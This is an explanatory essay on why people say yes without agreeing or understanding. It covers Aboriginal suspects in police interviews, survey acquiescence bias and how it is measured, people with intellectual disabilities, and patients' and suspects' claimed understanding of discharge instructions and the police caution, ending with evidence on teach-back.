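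Adults may also give a wrong but sincere yes because they misunderstand the question. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects* quotes Yami Lester, a Pitjantjatjara-language interpreter, who explained that someone who had got only as far as the driveway might say yes to "Did you go into his house?", because being in the driveway counted as being in the house. This is not gratuitous concurrence, since the same person would have said no if he had stayed in the street. The commission also describes chronic ear infections that leave many Aboriginal people partly deaf. Those affected learn to rely on lips and gestures, so an officer may not notice that a suspect is hearing only some of the words.

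If people say yes because they can't follow the question, then plainer words, an interpreter or a hearing aid should help even when the same officer asks the questions. Bad answers should also come mostly on the hard questions. Casey's answers fit this pattern, since she got the caution wrong but then told her story readily.

### Keeping the talk going, or ending it

In the first part of his book on Central Australia, Kenneth Liberman (1985) describes how people there produce "congeniality and consensus" together. For them, a flat no can damage both. When they talk to outsiders, Liberman argued, they may say yes to keep the conversation moving or to end it sooner, without meaning that they agree with what the outsider has just said.

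Saying yes without agreeing or understanding does not depend on anything specific to Aboriginal people. *The Hermeneutics of Intercultural Communication* (Liberman, 1984) describes conversations that seem comprehensible but leave both sides unsure what the other means, and it includes anthropologists, United Nations development workers and tourists among the people who have them. Most people who have travelled will recognise the experience of asking a stranger to repeat directions several times, still not understanding, and saying "yes, thank you" before going to ask someone else.

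People who say yes to keep a conversation smooth should behave differently from people who say yes to end it. The first group should say yes from the start, while the second should do so more often as the interview drags on and less often if they are free to leave.

Liberman's recordings are good evidence that people use yes in this way, but weaker evidence of why, because he did not vary who asked which questions. A better test would have the same person answer the same questions from a friend and from a police officer. If the yeses come from a convention of agreeable talk, the person should give many of the same yeses to the friend.

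### The questioner's power

Eades puts much more weight on who is asking. She treats the barristers' control over the boys in the Pinkenba hearing as part of a longer history of white control over Aboriginal people, and Gruber describes a chapter of Eades's book on how overpolicing and surveillance perpetuate that subordination. The Australian Law Reform Commission traces deference partly to courtesy and custom, and partly to the many years in which Aboriginal people lived and worked in subservient positions. On this view, people say yes because they or their parents have learned that contradicting a policeman has bad consequences.

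Justice Forster, the judge in the Anunga case, thought both explanations applied, writing that the response was probably "a combination of natural politeness" and an attitude to authority. He also noticed that the caution itself can puzzle suspects, who wonder why the officer is asking questions they don't have to answer. Such a suspect understands every word of the caution but concludes from the officer's behaviour that it can't be true.

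People who share the officer's language and culture also find it hard to refuse. Nadler and Trout argue that citizens in the United States often feel enormous pressure to say yes when a police officer asks to search them. They criticise courts for assuming that an armed officer's authority disappears when the officer phrases a demand as a question. Many of these people say yes even though they fully understand the request and would rather refuse.

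It is less clear that power explains why people say yes. Sommers, in *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*, calls the pressure needed to make people comply "shockingly minimal" and says observers are bad at recognising this. If a mild request is enough, an officer's gun and uniform may add little to the ordinary awkwardness of refusing someone to their face. And the yeses Sommers describes grant permission, while most disputed yeses in police interviews are about facts. A person might let an officer look in the car and still deny having robbed a shop.

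If people say yes because the questioner has power over them, they should say yes less often when an equal asks the same question in the same words. They should also give whichever answer the powerful person seems to want, so a barrister who is plainly hoping for a no should get one.

### Answering with the least effort

In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick proposed an explanation that applies even when no questioner is present. He argued that to answer a question properly, a person has to work out what it means, search memory for relevant facts, combine them into a judgement, and fit that judgement to the answers on offer. This is tiring, and a questionnaire may contain a hundred questions, so many people settle for an answer that is good enough. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon.

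Some people do all four steps carelessly. Others skip the search and the judgement altogether and give whatever answer looks reasonable. Krosnick expressed the likelihood of satisficing roughly as

difficulty of the question ÷ (ability × motivation).

These quantities have no natural units, so the formula only summarizes what should increase or reduce satisficing. But because it multiplies ability by motivation, a very able person with almost no interest in the survey should still satisfice a good deal.

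According to Krosnick, people lean towards yes because they tend to begin by looking for ways a statement could be true. Laziness alone would not favour yes over no, since both take one word. A man asked whether he enjoys his job may think of a colleague he likes and say yes. Asked on another day whether his job annoys him, he may think of the journey to work and say yes again. If he had kept thinking, he would have found reasons on both sides. Each yes has some basis in fact, so it means more than the yes of someone who hasn't followed the question.

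Fritzley, summarising a review by Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar, reports that adults' bias towards agreeing often disappears when the task is easy and tends to appear when they know little about the subject. Both findings fit satisficing, but they also fit any explanation in which people say yes when they are unsure. An anonymous questionnaire is a better test. Nobody is there to please or fear, so the bias should shrink if it comes from deference and remain if it comes from saving effort.

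Satisficing may help explain why a man would agree that he killed someone, even though he has every reason to think hard about the question. Gene Gibson's interviews lasted about nine hours. After questioning that long, a suspect may care more about getting out of the room than about any single answer, and he may be too tired to think carefully even if he wants to.

### Uncertainty, trust and the expectation of an answer

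In 1986, the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson and his colleague Noel Clark published a model of suggestibility in police interviews that combines several of the conditions already described.

Suppose an officer is interviewing a woman who saw a car drive away from a robbery. She is uncertain about some of what she saw. She trusts the officer to ask honest questions and not set traps. She also believes that a witness ought to know the answers and that the officer expects her to have them. Gudjonsson and Clark held that suggestibility requires all three conditions.

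The officer now asks, "The car was red, wasn't it?" She remembers a car but not its colour. She could say that she doesn't know, but she believes she ought to know. She could instead judge whether red is plausible, and since an honest officer presumably has some reason for saying it, she may accept it and say yes. She would be more likely to resist if she clearly remembered a blue car or suspected a trick.

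The officer's reaction affects the rest of the interview. If he nods, she learns that accepting his suggestions works. If he frowns or tells her to think again, she may conclude that her memory is worse than she thought and face the next question less certain. She may also change an answer that was right. Gudjonsson therefore treated giving in to leading questions and changing answers under criticism as separate tendencies, and someone may be prone to one and not the other.

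*Indicating when you do not know the answer* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2004) tested something close to the second and third conditions. In the study, 149 children aged 5 to 9 watched a staged event, and the interviewer had either been there too or been absent. Waterman recalls that, in this line of work, people were more likely to admit not knowing an answer when they believed the interviewer didn't know it either. An interviewer who saw the event and asks about it anyway sounds like a teacher giving a test, and pupils are expected to answer test questions. But an interviewer who was there also seems a more reliable source, so the comparison can't separate the effects of trust and expectation. The finding also concerns admissions of ignorance rather than yes answers, and some of the people who didn't admit ignorance will have guessed no.

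*The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006) gives some support to the model's claims about criticism. In the study, 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9 watched a 15-minute presentation. A week later, an interviewer asked them twenty questions, three times each. Repeating a question mildly suggests that the first answer was wrong. The children's answers to unanswerable questions got less accurate with repetition, and they changed these answers more often than their answers to answerable questions. Being unsure made them more likely to change their answers, and the interviewer's authority alone doesn't explain the difference because it was the same throughout.

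But uncertainty alone does not make people say yes. In their second experiment, Fritzley and colleagues questioned children again after a week, with the objects out of sight. The children remembered less, and the four- and five-year-olds answered "no" more often. The questions gave no hint about which answer the adult preferred, so this result is compatible with the model, in which an unsure person still needs a suggestion to accept. Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) cite several studies in which adults, too, gave substantive answers to unanswerable questions, as long as the questions were reasonably plausible.

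The woman in the example ends up thinking that the car probably was red. Gudjonsson used the word compliance for people who go along with a questioner while privately disagreeing, and much gratuitous concurrence is closer to compliance than to suggestibility. A witness who distrusts a hostile officer should be less suggestible, because she examines his questions for traps, but if she is also afraid of him, she may be more compliant. An interviewer who warns a frightened suspect that the police sometimes use trick questions might therefore protect the suspect's memory without making his yeses more reliable.

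### Several causes at once

The causes usually work together, and often one leads a person to answer while another leads them to say yes. For example, a partly deaf man may miss half of a policeman's question. He can reply without finding out what he missed because it is a yes/no question, and he would rather say yes because a policeman is asking. If the question were open-ended or came from someone else, he might ask to hear it again.

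A person's mix of reasons for saying yes can also change during an interview. The same man might say yes out of courtesy in the morning and out of exhaustion by late afternoon. In R v Kina (1993), a Queensland court overturned an Aboriginal woman's murder conviction because her lawyers had never learned her side of the story. Eades reports that the judges cited "cultural, psychological and personal factors" in the failure of communication, without trying to reduce them to one.

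Questioners can misattribute a person's "yes" to culture more easily than to any other cause. Many people who grow up with a convention of agreeing in conversation also learn the mainstream convention and switch between the two. Eades names the Aboriginal public figures Marcia Langton and Warren Mundine as people for whom a court would presumably not need evidence about Aboriginal ways of using English.

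Suppose 60 in 100 members of a community habitually say yes to a third of an officer's questions, whether or not they agree or understand. Then only one in five of his questions to the community will get an automatic yes. If he treated every yes as meaningless, he would discard a lot of good evidence, much of it from people trying to report a crime.

A cultural explanation can also stop the officer from looking for another one. If he thinks a suspect gives short, agreeable answers because the man is Aboriginal, he may not check whether the man can hear him. He may also never ask why a white suspect keeps saying yes. It would be more useful to change something about the interview and see whether the answers change.

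| Cause | What should raise yes-saying | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping talk smooth or ending it | Awkward or long conversations, even between equals | Room for silence and disagreement; freedom to leave |
| The questioner's power | A questioner who can punish and plainly wants a yes | The same question from an equal |
| Not understanding the words | Hard words or poor hearing, when no is awkward to say | Plain words, an interpreter, help with hearing |
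| The form of the question | Leading questions that invite a yes | Open questions |
| Least effort | Hard questions, tiredness, lack of interest | Easy questions, rest, a reason to be accurate |
| Uncertainty, trust and expectation | A vague memory, a trusted questioner who seems to know, criticism of earlier answers | A clear memory, suspicion, a questioner who admits ignorance |

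## How is yes-saying measured, and how large is it?

If 80 of 100 people say yes to "Are you usually happy?", perhaps all 80 are. A researcher can't tell from the count how many would have said yes even if they weren't, because a yes can be true whatever led the person to say it. Asking people whether they meant it doesn't help much, since that is another yes/no question.

Researchers measure yes-saying by asking the same person two opposite questions, by giving opposite wordings of a question to two random halves of a sample, or by asking questions whose answers they already know.

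### Asking the same person both ways

Suppose the researcher also asks "Are you usually sad?" and 45 of the 100 people say yes. This is a reversed item, because a yes to it means the opposite of a yes to the first question. The two questions together got 125 yeses from 100 people, so at least 25 people must have said yes to both.

The number of people who said yes to both questions may be higher than 25. Someone who says yes to both contributes two yeses, someone who says no to both contributes none, and everyone else contributes one. The 25 extra yeses therefore equal the number of people who said yes to both minus the number who said no to both. If ten people said no to both, 35 said yes to both.

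People who answer carelessly, as if tossing a coin, should say no to both a statement and its reversal about as often as they say yes to both. In a 1999 review, Krosnick, who proposed the satisficing theory, averaged seven studies that asked people about both versions. He found that 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Carelessness could explain the 10% and a similar share of the 22%, but not the remaining 12 points.

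Some people who say yes to both questions may mean it. A recently widowed man might be cheerful most mornings and miserable most evenings, and "usually" can describe both. The researcher could replace one question with an exact negation of the other, such as "Are you usually not happy?", but negative questions are harder to follow. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* (2023) reports that people with cognitive limitations find them especially difficult.

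### Separating the bias from the trait

Many questionnaires ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose a woman rates statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so the midpoint, m, is 3. Some statements are forward items, such as "I worry about things", where agreeing indicates that she is a worrier. Others are reversed, such as "I keep my cool".

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as a combination of the person's trait, a bias towards one end of the scale, and random error. The trait pushes her ratings in opposite directions on the two kinds of item, while the bias pushes them the same way. If T is the trait, B is the bias, F is her mean rating on forward items and R is her mean rating on reversed items, then, ignoring the error,

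F = T + B

R = (2m − T) + B

The term 2m − T is the trait's mirror image on the other side of the midpoint. Someone whose worrying would put her at 4 on the forward items should be at 2 on the reversed ones. Adding the two equations removes the trait, and subtracting one from the other removes the bias:

B = (F + R)/2 − m

T = m + (F − R)/2

Suppose the woman averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reversed ones. Her bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8, and her trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4. If the questionnaire had contained only forward items, she would have scored 4.2 and seemed very anxious, although her trait estimate using both kinds is only slightly above the midpoint of 3.

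The correction assumes that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. This may be wrong if the reversed items are harder, since people tend to agree more when a question is difficult. The correction also can't recover information that the person never gave. A man who ticks 4 all the way down the page without reading gets a bias of 1 and a trait estimate of 3, the same trait estimate as someone who read every item and worries a moderate amount. More elaborate statistics may not solve this problem. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (2021) reports that one such method did not improve estimates of individual people's scores.

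Meyer and colleagues are mainly interested in applying these formulas to language models, but they also applied them to 20,993 people's answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire. Bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people, depending on the trait, and the trait itself accounted for the rest. Most people's bias was close to zero.

These percentages describe how much people differ in their bias, not how large the bias is. If everyone in the sample had the same bias of 0.8, it would inflate every rating but account for none of the variation between people.

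A weak correlation between answers to opposite statements is poor evidence of yes-saying unless the researcher also shows that the contradictions lean towards yes. People who agree that they enjoy socialising should disagree that they don't, so the two answers should have a strong negative correlation. Krosnick reports an average correlation of only −0.22 across more than 40 older studies. In the personality data, the correlations between people's average answers to forward and reversed statements ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. The older studies therefore seem to show much more bias, but much of the difference is probably noise, because a single misread statement can spoil a comparison between two answers while hardly affecting an average of thirty.

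### Giving each half of a sample a different wording

People who are asked both versions of a question may notice and adjust their second answer to match the first. A researcher can prevent this by showing each person only one version, chosen at random. For example, half the sample sees "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half sees "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same beliefs. If nobody is agreeing regardless of what the statement says, the share who call the first statement true should match the share who call the second one false. This method can measure yes-saying in the sample as a whole, but it can't identify which people were agreeing with everything.

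The political scientists Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), used this design for 53 questions across six surveys in the United States and China. For all but one question, more people endorsed the belief when that meant agreeing with a statement than when it meant disagreeing with the opposite statement. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails on October 28, 2016, but only 22% disagreed with the statement that he hadn't.

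If the bias is equally strong in both versions, the best estimate of the true share is halfway between the two results, at 43%. Each result is then off by 21 points, so the gap between them is twice the bias in either one. This is the same calculation as for the rating scale, applied to a population.

Such a large gap is unusual. The claim in the paper's abstract that the bias inflates estimates "by up to 50%" describes the extreme cases. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein reanalysed one of the American surveys in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026) and found an average gap of 14.7 percentage points. They repeated the experiment in August 2025 with some new questions added. The gap was 11.7 points among 2,193 people on the original survey platform, but only 4.9 points among 3,036 people on a panel with a better record for honest and careful answers.

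So more than half of the gap on the original platform may have come from the kind of people who answered there. Some people take online surveys for money and click through them as fast as they can, and many of them agree with whatever is on the screen. Their answers are little evidence of how people behave when someone asks them a question and waits for the answer. Still, a gap of about 5 points remained on the better panel, where there was no interviewer in the room to please or fear.

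Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people were more prone to yes-saying, as earlier researchers had found. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105, a code for a missing answer, and the analysis had treated this as a real value on an eight-category scale. With those 14 people removed, the most educated people seemed to agree most.

Cruz and colleagues found the same odd pattern when they returned to the original platform, but they found no relationship on the better panel. They concluded that some respondents had falsely claimed to have postgraduate degrees and then answered carelessly. A weaker version of the pattern remained even among people on the original platform who passed every attention check.

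Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. The gaps were generally larger in China than in the United States, reaching 43 points on whether Barack Obama was born abroad. But many of the questions were about American politics, which Chinese respondents had less reason to know about, so the difference may not be cultural. An American asked about the birthplace of a Chinese provincial governor might also agree with any birthplace suggested in the question. To measure a cultural difference, a researcher would need questions that are equally familiar in both countries, and translations in which "yes" is used in the same way.

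Even a modest bias toward saying yes can badly distort a survey when few people hold the belief in question. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 believe a conspiracy theory, and a tenth of the other 950 agree with it regardless. Then 145 people will say yes, 95 of whom don't believe it. If 600 people believed it and a tenth of the other 400 agreed regardless, only 40 of the 640 who said yes wouldn't believe it. Likewise, the less likely an accusation is to be true before a suspect answers, the less a yes should persuade the detective.

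### Asking questions with a known answer

Researchers can judge an answer directly if they already know the truth. Fritzley did this when she asked children about objects in front of them. But if the right answer is always no, researchers can't distinguish a person who favours yes from one who doesn't know the answers, so a good test includes equal numbers of questions whose right answer is yes and questions whose right answer is no.

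Suppose a woman answers 20 questions whose correct answer is yes and 20 whose correct answer is no. She gets 18 of the first kind right and 12 of the second. If she were only ignorant, she should have done about equally badly on both. Instead she said yes 26 times, when the right number was 20. She says yes to 90% of true suggestions and 40% of false ones, so if a suggestion was equally likely to be true or false, her yes should raise the questioner's estimate that it is true from 50% to about 69%. The officer in the invented case needed this calculation, and a known-answer test supplies the two rates. But those rates cover only the questions in the test, and she might do much worse on questions about her legal rights.

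Krosnick reports that people answer factual yes/no and true/false questions correctly more often when the right answer is yes or true. When people say they are guessing, they also choose "true" more often than "false". In one version, experimenters asked no questions and told people to guess which answers the experimenter was thinking of. People guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". Since there were no questions, the preference for agreeing could not have come from their content.

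Some surveys include questions whose only honest answer is no. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (2023) reports that 11.9% of respondents said they knew the meaning of the made-up word "wuttlet", 12.2% said they could name every US senator in history, and 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

These answers are false, but they don't all show a preference for yes. Someone who clicks at random will report a fatal heart attack half the time, so if 11.6% of respondents clicked at random and everyone else told the truth, 5.8% would report one. To rule out random clicking, the researchers would also need to ask questions like "Have you ever drunk a glass of water?" and count how many people answer no.

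These answers distorted the survey's other results, whatever led people to give them. The same people also tended to report swallowing cleaning products. In one sample, reports of dangerous cleaning practices accounted for 27.2% of the variation in health symptoms among respondents the researchers had classed as problematic, but only 3.5% among the rest. Someone who says yes to everything will report both drinking bleach and feeling ill afterwards, and an analyst may conclude that the bleach caused the illness.

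### What an effect of 10% means

Krosnick concluded that the average acquiescence effect is about 10%, a figure later writers often repeat. It roughly summarizes several comparisons. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion and 42% disagreed with its opposite. In another eight studies, support for a view was 14 percentage points higher when people were asked whether they agreed with it than when they had to choose between it and an alternative. He also found that people agreed with both an assertion and its opposite more often than they disagreed with both, by 12 percentage points.

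The comparisons don't all measure the same thing. In the first, the bias raises the 52% and lowers the 42%, so the 10-point gap suggests each figure is off by about 5 points. In the second, only the agreement question is subject to the bias, so the 14-point gap may be its full effect on a single wording. The 10% is best read as an indication of how much a question's wording typically changes the results.

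The figure doesn't show whether one person in ten says yes to everything or many people each agree automatically with a few questions that they find hard or dull. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to follow the same people across different questions and over time.

Krosnick summarises dozens of such studies. People's tendency to agree looks fairly stable over months but much less so over years. Its correlation with the same measure taken later is about 0.75 after one month, 0.67 after four months and only about 0.35 after four years. The tendency also varies with the questions. When people answer two sets of yes/no questions on different subjects on the same occasion, their tendencies to say yes correlate at only 0.16, which means that one set accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. For agree/disagree questions, the correlation is 0.34. A person's answers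 are also more alike on items that are close together in a questionnaire, which suggests that part of the bias is a passing state, like a mood.

*Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* (2024) cites studies in which people with lower cognitive ability agreed more often with personality questionnaire items, regardless of content. But a lawyer can learn little from a questionnaire score about whether a particular witness's yes is reliable, and even less from a national average. The people surveyed were not under the pressure of a murder charge, and most could stop answering whenever they liked.

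### People with intellectual disabilities

Outside the research on Aboriginal English, the best-known claim that a whole group is prone to yes-saying concerns people with intellectual disabilities. In 1981 the psychologist Carol Sigelman and her colleagues published *When in doubt say yes*, about interviews with members of this group. Among other checks, they asked pairs of opposite questions, and many interviewees said yes to both. The researchers concluded that yes/no questions were a poor way to find out what these people thought.

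*Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) describes how the idea then became widely accepted as a fact about the people themselves, a disposition they carried from one interview to the next. That view goes further than the evidence, because a contradictory pair of answers shows that at least one of them is unreliable, but not whether the person, the question or the interviewer was the cause.

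Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, put much of the blame for acquiescence on the interviewers. They closely examined recorded quality-of-life interviews and found that interviewers reworded questions and kept asking until they got an answer that seemed plausible and fitted the form. People who changed their answers in response looked acquiescent, but Rapley and Antaki called many of these answers "pseudo-acquiescent".

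Pilnick and colleagues discuss an example from Rapley in which a woman called Anne answered a question with "no". This was a perfectly good reply, but the interviewer had to record "never", "sometimes" or "usually". Anne stood by her answer when the interviewer asked, "Never?" and again when the interviewer offered "sometimes". She changed her answer to one of the options on the form only when the interviewer added "or usually".

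Anne resisted twice before changing her answer, but someone who saw only the completed form might notice that her answer contradicted something she had said earlier and count her as a yes-sayer. She may have changed it because she reasonably inferred from the interviewer's persistence that "no" was the wrong kind of reply. Rapley and Antaki also found cases of "anti-acquiescence", in which people refused to change their answers under pressure, which we wouldn't expect from people who agree out of a general wish to please.

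Eades made a similar argument about David's cross-examination in the Pinkenba case. A close reading of selected exchanges can show how an interviewer creates a contradiction, but not how many contradictions arise this way. A researcher could find out by recording every interview and scoring only the first answer to each question. If people with intellectual disabilities still said yes to both questions in a pair, the interviewer's persistence could not be the reason. Persistence also cannot explain the bias in online surveys, where nobody asks again.

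In a 2002 review, the psychologists Mick Finlay and Evanthia Lyons argued that people with intellectual disabilities are more likely to say yes regardless of what is asked when a question is grammatically complicated or calls for a difficult judgement, and that submissiveness is often the wrong explanation. "Are you usually happy?" is short, but answering it properly means recalling many days, deciding how happy each one was, and judging whether the happy days were frequent enough to count as "usually". Many people without a disability would find that hard if they took the question seriously.

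Later research supports this. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reports that questions about frequency, time or abstract ideas cause particular trouble, and that people are more likely to give biased answers when a question demands more thought. So someone who gives contradictory answers about happiness may be reliable about simpler things. The disability still matters, because the same question can be easy for one person and hard for another.

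Sigelman's warning about yes/no questions is therefore better supported than the idea of a submissive personality. If a man says yes to both "Are you usually happy?" and "Are you usually sad?", a social worker has good reason to distrust both answers. She has much less reason to distrust a yes when she asks whether he lives with his sister, and she would be wrong to write in his file that he agrees with everything.

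## Does "Yes, I understand" show that a patient or suspect understands?

A questioner can immediately check a yes to "Do you understand?" by asking the person to explain. Researchers have done this with hospital patients and criminal suspects, and in both groups many more people said they understood than could show that they did.

### Patients going home

*Quality of Discharge Practices and Patient Understanding at an Academic Medical Center* followed 395 people aged 65 or over who had been in hospital with heart failure, pneumonia or acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). According to I.M. Matters (2013), researchers phoned them within a week of discharge and compared their explanations with their medical records. In these calls, 349 patients (95.6%) said they understood why they had been in hospital, but only 218 (59.6%) could describe their diagnosis accurately.

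So at least 131 of the 349 patients who said yes could not describe it. Even if all 218 patients who could describe it said yes, a yes should raise a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient understands from about 60% to only about 62%.

Patients could earn full credit on the test using everyday words. In *Predictors for patients understanding reason for hospitalization*, which covers patients with the same three illnesses, "fluid in the legs" or "weak heart" earned full credit for heart failure. "Trouble breathing" earned partial credit, and "my doctor told me to come in" earned none. Of the patients interviewed by phone, 32.2% could describe only their symptoms and 8.2% showed no understanding.

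A woman who says she went to hospital because she couldn't breathe has given a true reason, and she may reasonably think she understands. But if she doesn't know that her heart caused the problem, she may not see why she should keep taking heart tablets once her breathing improves. Whether her "yes" was wrong depends on what the doctor meant by "understand", which isn't clear from the question.

The hospital was partly responsible, because about a quarter of the written reasons for admission used language patients were unlikely to follow. Some patients may also have understood at the time and forgotten within the week.

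Forgetting is a less likely explanation when researchers test people as they leave. In one study, interviewers asked 140 English-speaking emergency patients or their caregivers to rate their own understanding of the diagnosis, the care they had received, what to do at home and when to come back, and then to explain each of these. Of the participants, 78% showed deficient understanding of at least one topic, and 51% of at least two. When their understanding was deficient, they reported difficulty only 20% of the time.

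Some patients who wrongly said they understood may have been too embarrassed to admit confusion to an interviewer, but many probably believed they had understood. Someone who makes this mistake is not showing gratuitous concurrence, because she would say no if she noticed the problem. A kinder manner might encourage an embarrassed patient to speak up, but it won't help a patient who thinks there is nothing to ask. Asking patients to explain what they were told can reveal both problems.

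Doctors seem to rarely check whether patients understand. *Identifying Facilitators and Inhibitors of Shared Understanding* cites research in which only 16% of emergency patients were asked at discharge whether they had questions, and no doctor confirmed that a patient had understood.

### A dialysis unit in Darwin

For *Sharing the true stories* (2002), Cass, Lowell and colleagues filmed five conversations between health staff and Aboriginal kidney patients in the Northern Territory. The patients were Yolngu, from north-east Arnhem Land, and none spoke English as a first language. The researchers then interviewed the patients and staff separately, each in their own first language, and went through the recordings with them.

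A physician once asked a woman how much she drank each day. She confidently answered two or three cups, and the physician believed her. It later emerged that she knew this was the expected answer, but thought the limit was two cups of fizzy drink and that she could have tea or water whenever she liked.

Cass and colleagues call the patient's answer gratuitous concurrence, although she never said yes. They found yes/no questions especially likely to produce it, but "how much?" also produced it here because she already knew what amount the physician wanted to hear. Asking what she had drunk since breakfast, and from what container, might have worked better.

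Another patient, Ms C, had been on dialysis for five years. She spoke fluent conversational English and had graduate qualifications as a teacher. A nurse went through her monthly blood results, stressing that her haemoglobin was low. Ms C said afterwards, "I didn't have any misunderstanding," and the nurse also thought the conversation had gone well. But Ms C believed all her results were normal, and she couldn't name most of her medicines.

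Ms C was probably sincere, since the nurse was no longer the one asking. Her case is more like those of the English-speaking emergency patients than that of the woman who gave the expected answer about her drinks. Staff who attributed both women's answers to Aboriginal politeness would be wrong about Ms C.

Five conversations, chosen to be as varied as possible, show how staff can miss such misunderstandings but can't show how common they are. Charles Darwin University's project summary, *Sharing the True Stories*, calls the failure to recognise miscommunication its "most dangerous feature". A satisfaction survey would not have caught Ms C's misunderstanding, because both she and the nurse were satisfied.

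None of the staff in the five conversations called a professional interpreter, although an Aboriginal interpreter service existed. In *Sharing the True Stories*, the project's second stage, Coulehan, Brown and colleagues (2005) reported that patients and their families benefited when staff used interpreters effectively and both sides had suitable educational materials. An interpreter is only a partial solution, because explaining a fluid limit also requires some shared idea of what kidneys do. Cass and colleagues found that staff and patients often lacked that shared idea.

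Patients with little English sometimes admit that they don't understand. *Patients Understanding of their Diagnosis and Treatment Plans During Discharge* describes an emergency ward that gave patients written instructions in English, though only 30% could read English sentences. About half said they understood their condition, and only 7% could name their drugs.

### The police caution

Before questioning suspects in England and Wales, police officers recite a caution of 37 words in three sentences. The first and last, like the Australian caution, cover the right to silence and the use of answers as evidence. The middle sentence, which is harder to understand, warns suspects that they may harm their defence if they leave out something now that they later rely on in court. *It's only 37 words long*, by the LCCSA, an association of London defence solicitors, quotes a plainer version used by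 some officers, in which the court "may be less willing to believe you".

Clare, Gudjonsson and Harari (1998), in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales)*, asked people to explain the caution one sentence at a time. About one in ten members of the public explained all three sentences correctly, compared with six in ten students preparing for university and nine in ten police officers. The public sample had only 15 people, so one in ten means one or two of them. All the groups had more trouble explaining the caution when they heard it all at once, as a suspect would.

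In *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales) among suspects*, Fenner, Gudjonsson and Clare (2002) compared what people said they understood with what they could explain. They tested 30 suspects at police stations and 24 people of similar intellectual ability at a nearby job centre. After hearing the caution as the police would give it, 52 of the 54 said they had fully understood it, but none of them had. Even under the best conditions the researchers could arrange, only six people showed full understanding.

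People claimed to understand even when they were not in custody. Only two people in the whole study did not claim full understanding, so at least 22 of the 24 at the job centre did, though they were not under arrest and had no interview to get through. Fear of the police may still make a suspect more likely to say yes.

In *Comprehending the Scottish caution*, Cooke and Philip (1998) tested 100 convicted young offenders in Scotland. Eighty-nine said they fully understood the caution, but only 11 of the 100 did. If all 11 were among the 89, then 78 of the 89 claims were wrong, and hearing a yes should raise an officer's estimate that a young offender fully understands from 11% to about 12%.

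These tests may be somewhat too strict. Explaining a legal warning aloud takes verbal skill as well as understanding, and Cooke and Philip found that people's scores were linked to their cognitive functioning. Fenner's result shows that people who said they had understood everything had not, but some of the 54 may still have known they had a right to silence, even if they got the middle sentence of the warning wrong.

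Police officers can add to suspects' misunderstanding of the caution. Sim and Lamb (2018), in *An analysis of how the police 'caution' is presented to juvenile suspects*, examined 38 cautions from 31 interviews in England. Officers tended to speak too fast for young people to follow. The suspects often said they understood but failed to show it when asked. Officers often then explained the caution, but some of their explanations were wrong. *Reading the rights* (2000), a study of 50 officers and 100 detainees, also found that officers paraphrased the caution in very different ways. An officer who slightly misunderstands the caution may accept a suspect's wrong explanation or reject a correct one.

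When a suspect needs an interpreter, the interpreter has to understand the caution too. *'Let me put it simply...'* (2000) examined recordings of twenty police interviews conducted through French interpreters, who appeared to have difficulty with the caution, and argued for a standard translation of both the caution and its explanation. Without one, a suspect may sincerely say yes to a caution that differs from the one the officer gave.

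### Asking people to explain it back

Clinicians have turned this kind of test into a routine called teach-back, in which they ask people to explain in their own words what they have been told. Guidance from AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes roughly the following steps:

1. Explain one small piece of information in plain language.
2. Ask the patient to put it in their own words, making clear that you are checking how well you explained it.
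3. If something is missing or wrong, explain it again in a different way.
4. Ask again, and repeat until the explanation is right. Then move on to the next piece.

Patients are likely to answer yes to "Does that make sense?" whether or not they understand. A better question is "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?", because it makes the patient supply the content and doesn't sound like an exam. For physical tasks, AHRQ recommends a "show-me" version, in which the clinician might hand over some pills and ask the patient to show how they will take them.

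AHRQ quotes a clinician who tried teach-back on five patients. One mother could not repeat any of the instructions she had just heard, and the clinician said, "I had no idea she did not understand." The mother could repeat them after a second explanation.

AHRQ also advises clinicians to make teach-back a required part of informed consent, as three American health quality organisations recommend. The stakes are different in informed consent because the patient's yes gives permission. If she thinks the surgeon will remove a lump but he plans to remove the breast, she has not agreed to that operation, even if she has signed the form.

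### Does teach-back improve understanding?

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, tested teach-back in a Dutch emergency department. Doctors first discharged 239 patients in the usual way. After training, nurses used teach-back with another 244 patients once the doctor had finished. A researcher then asked both groups about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back.

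Among patients discharged in the usual way, 49% had a gap in at least one of these areas, compared with 11.9% after teach-back. When researchers phoned two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes.

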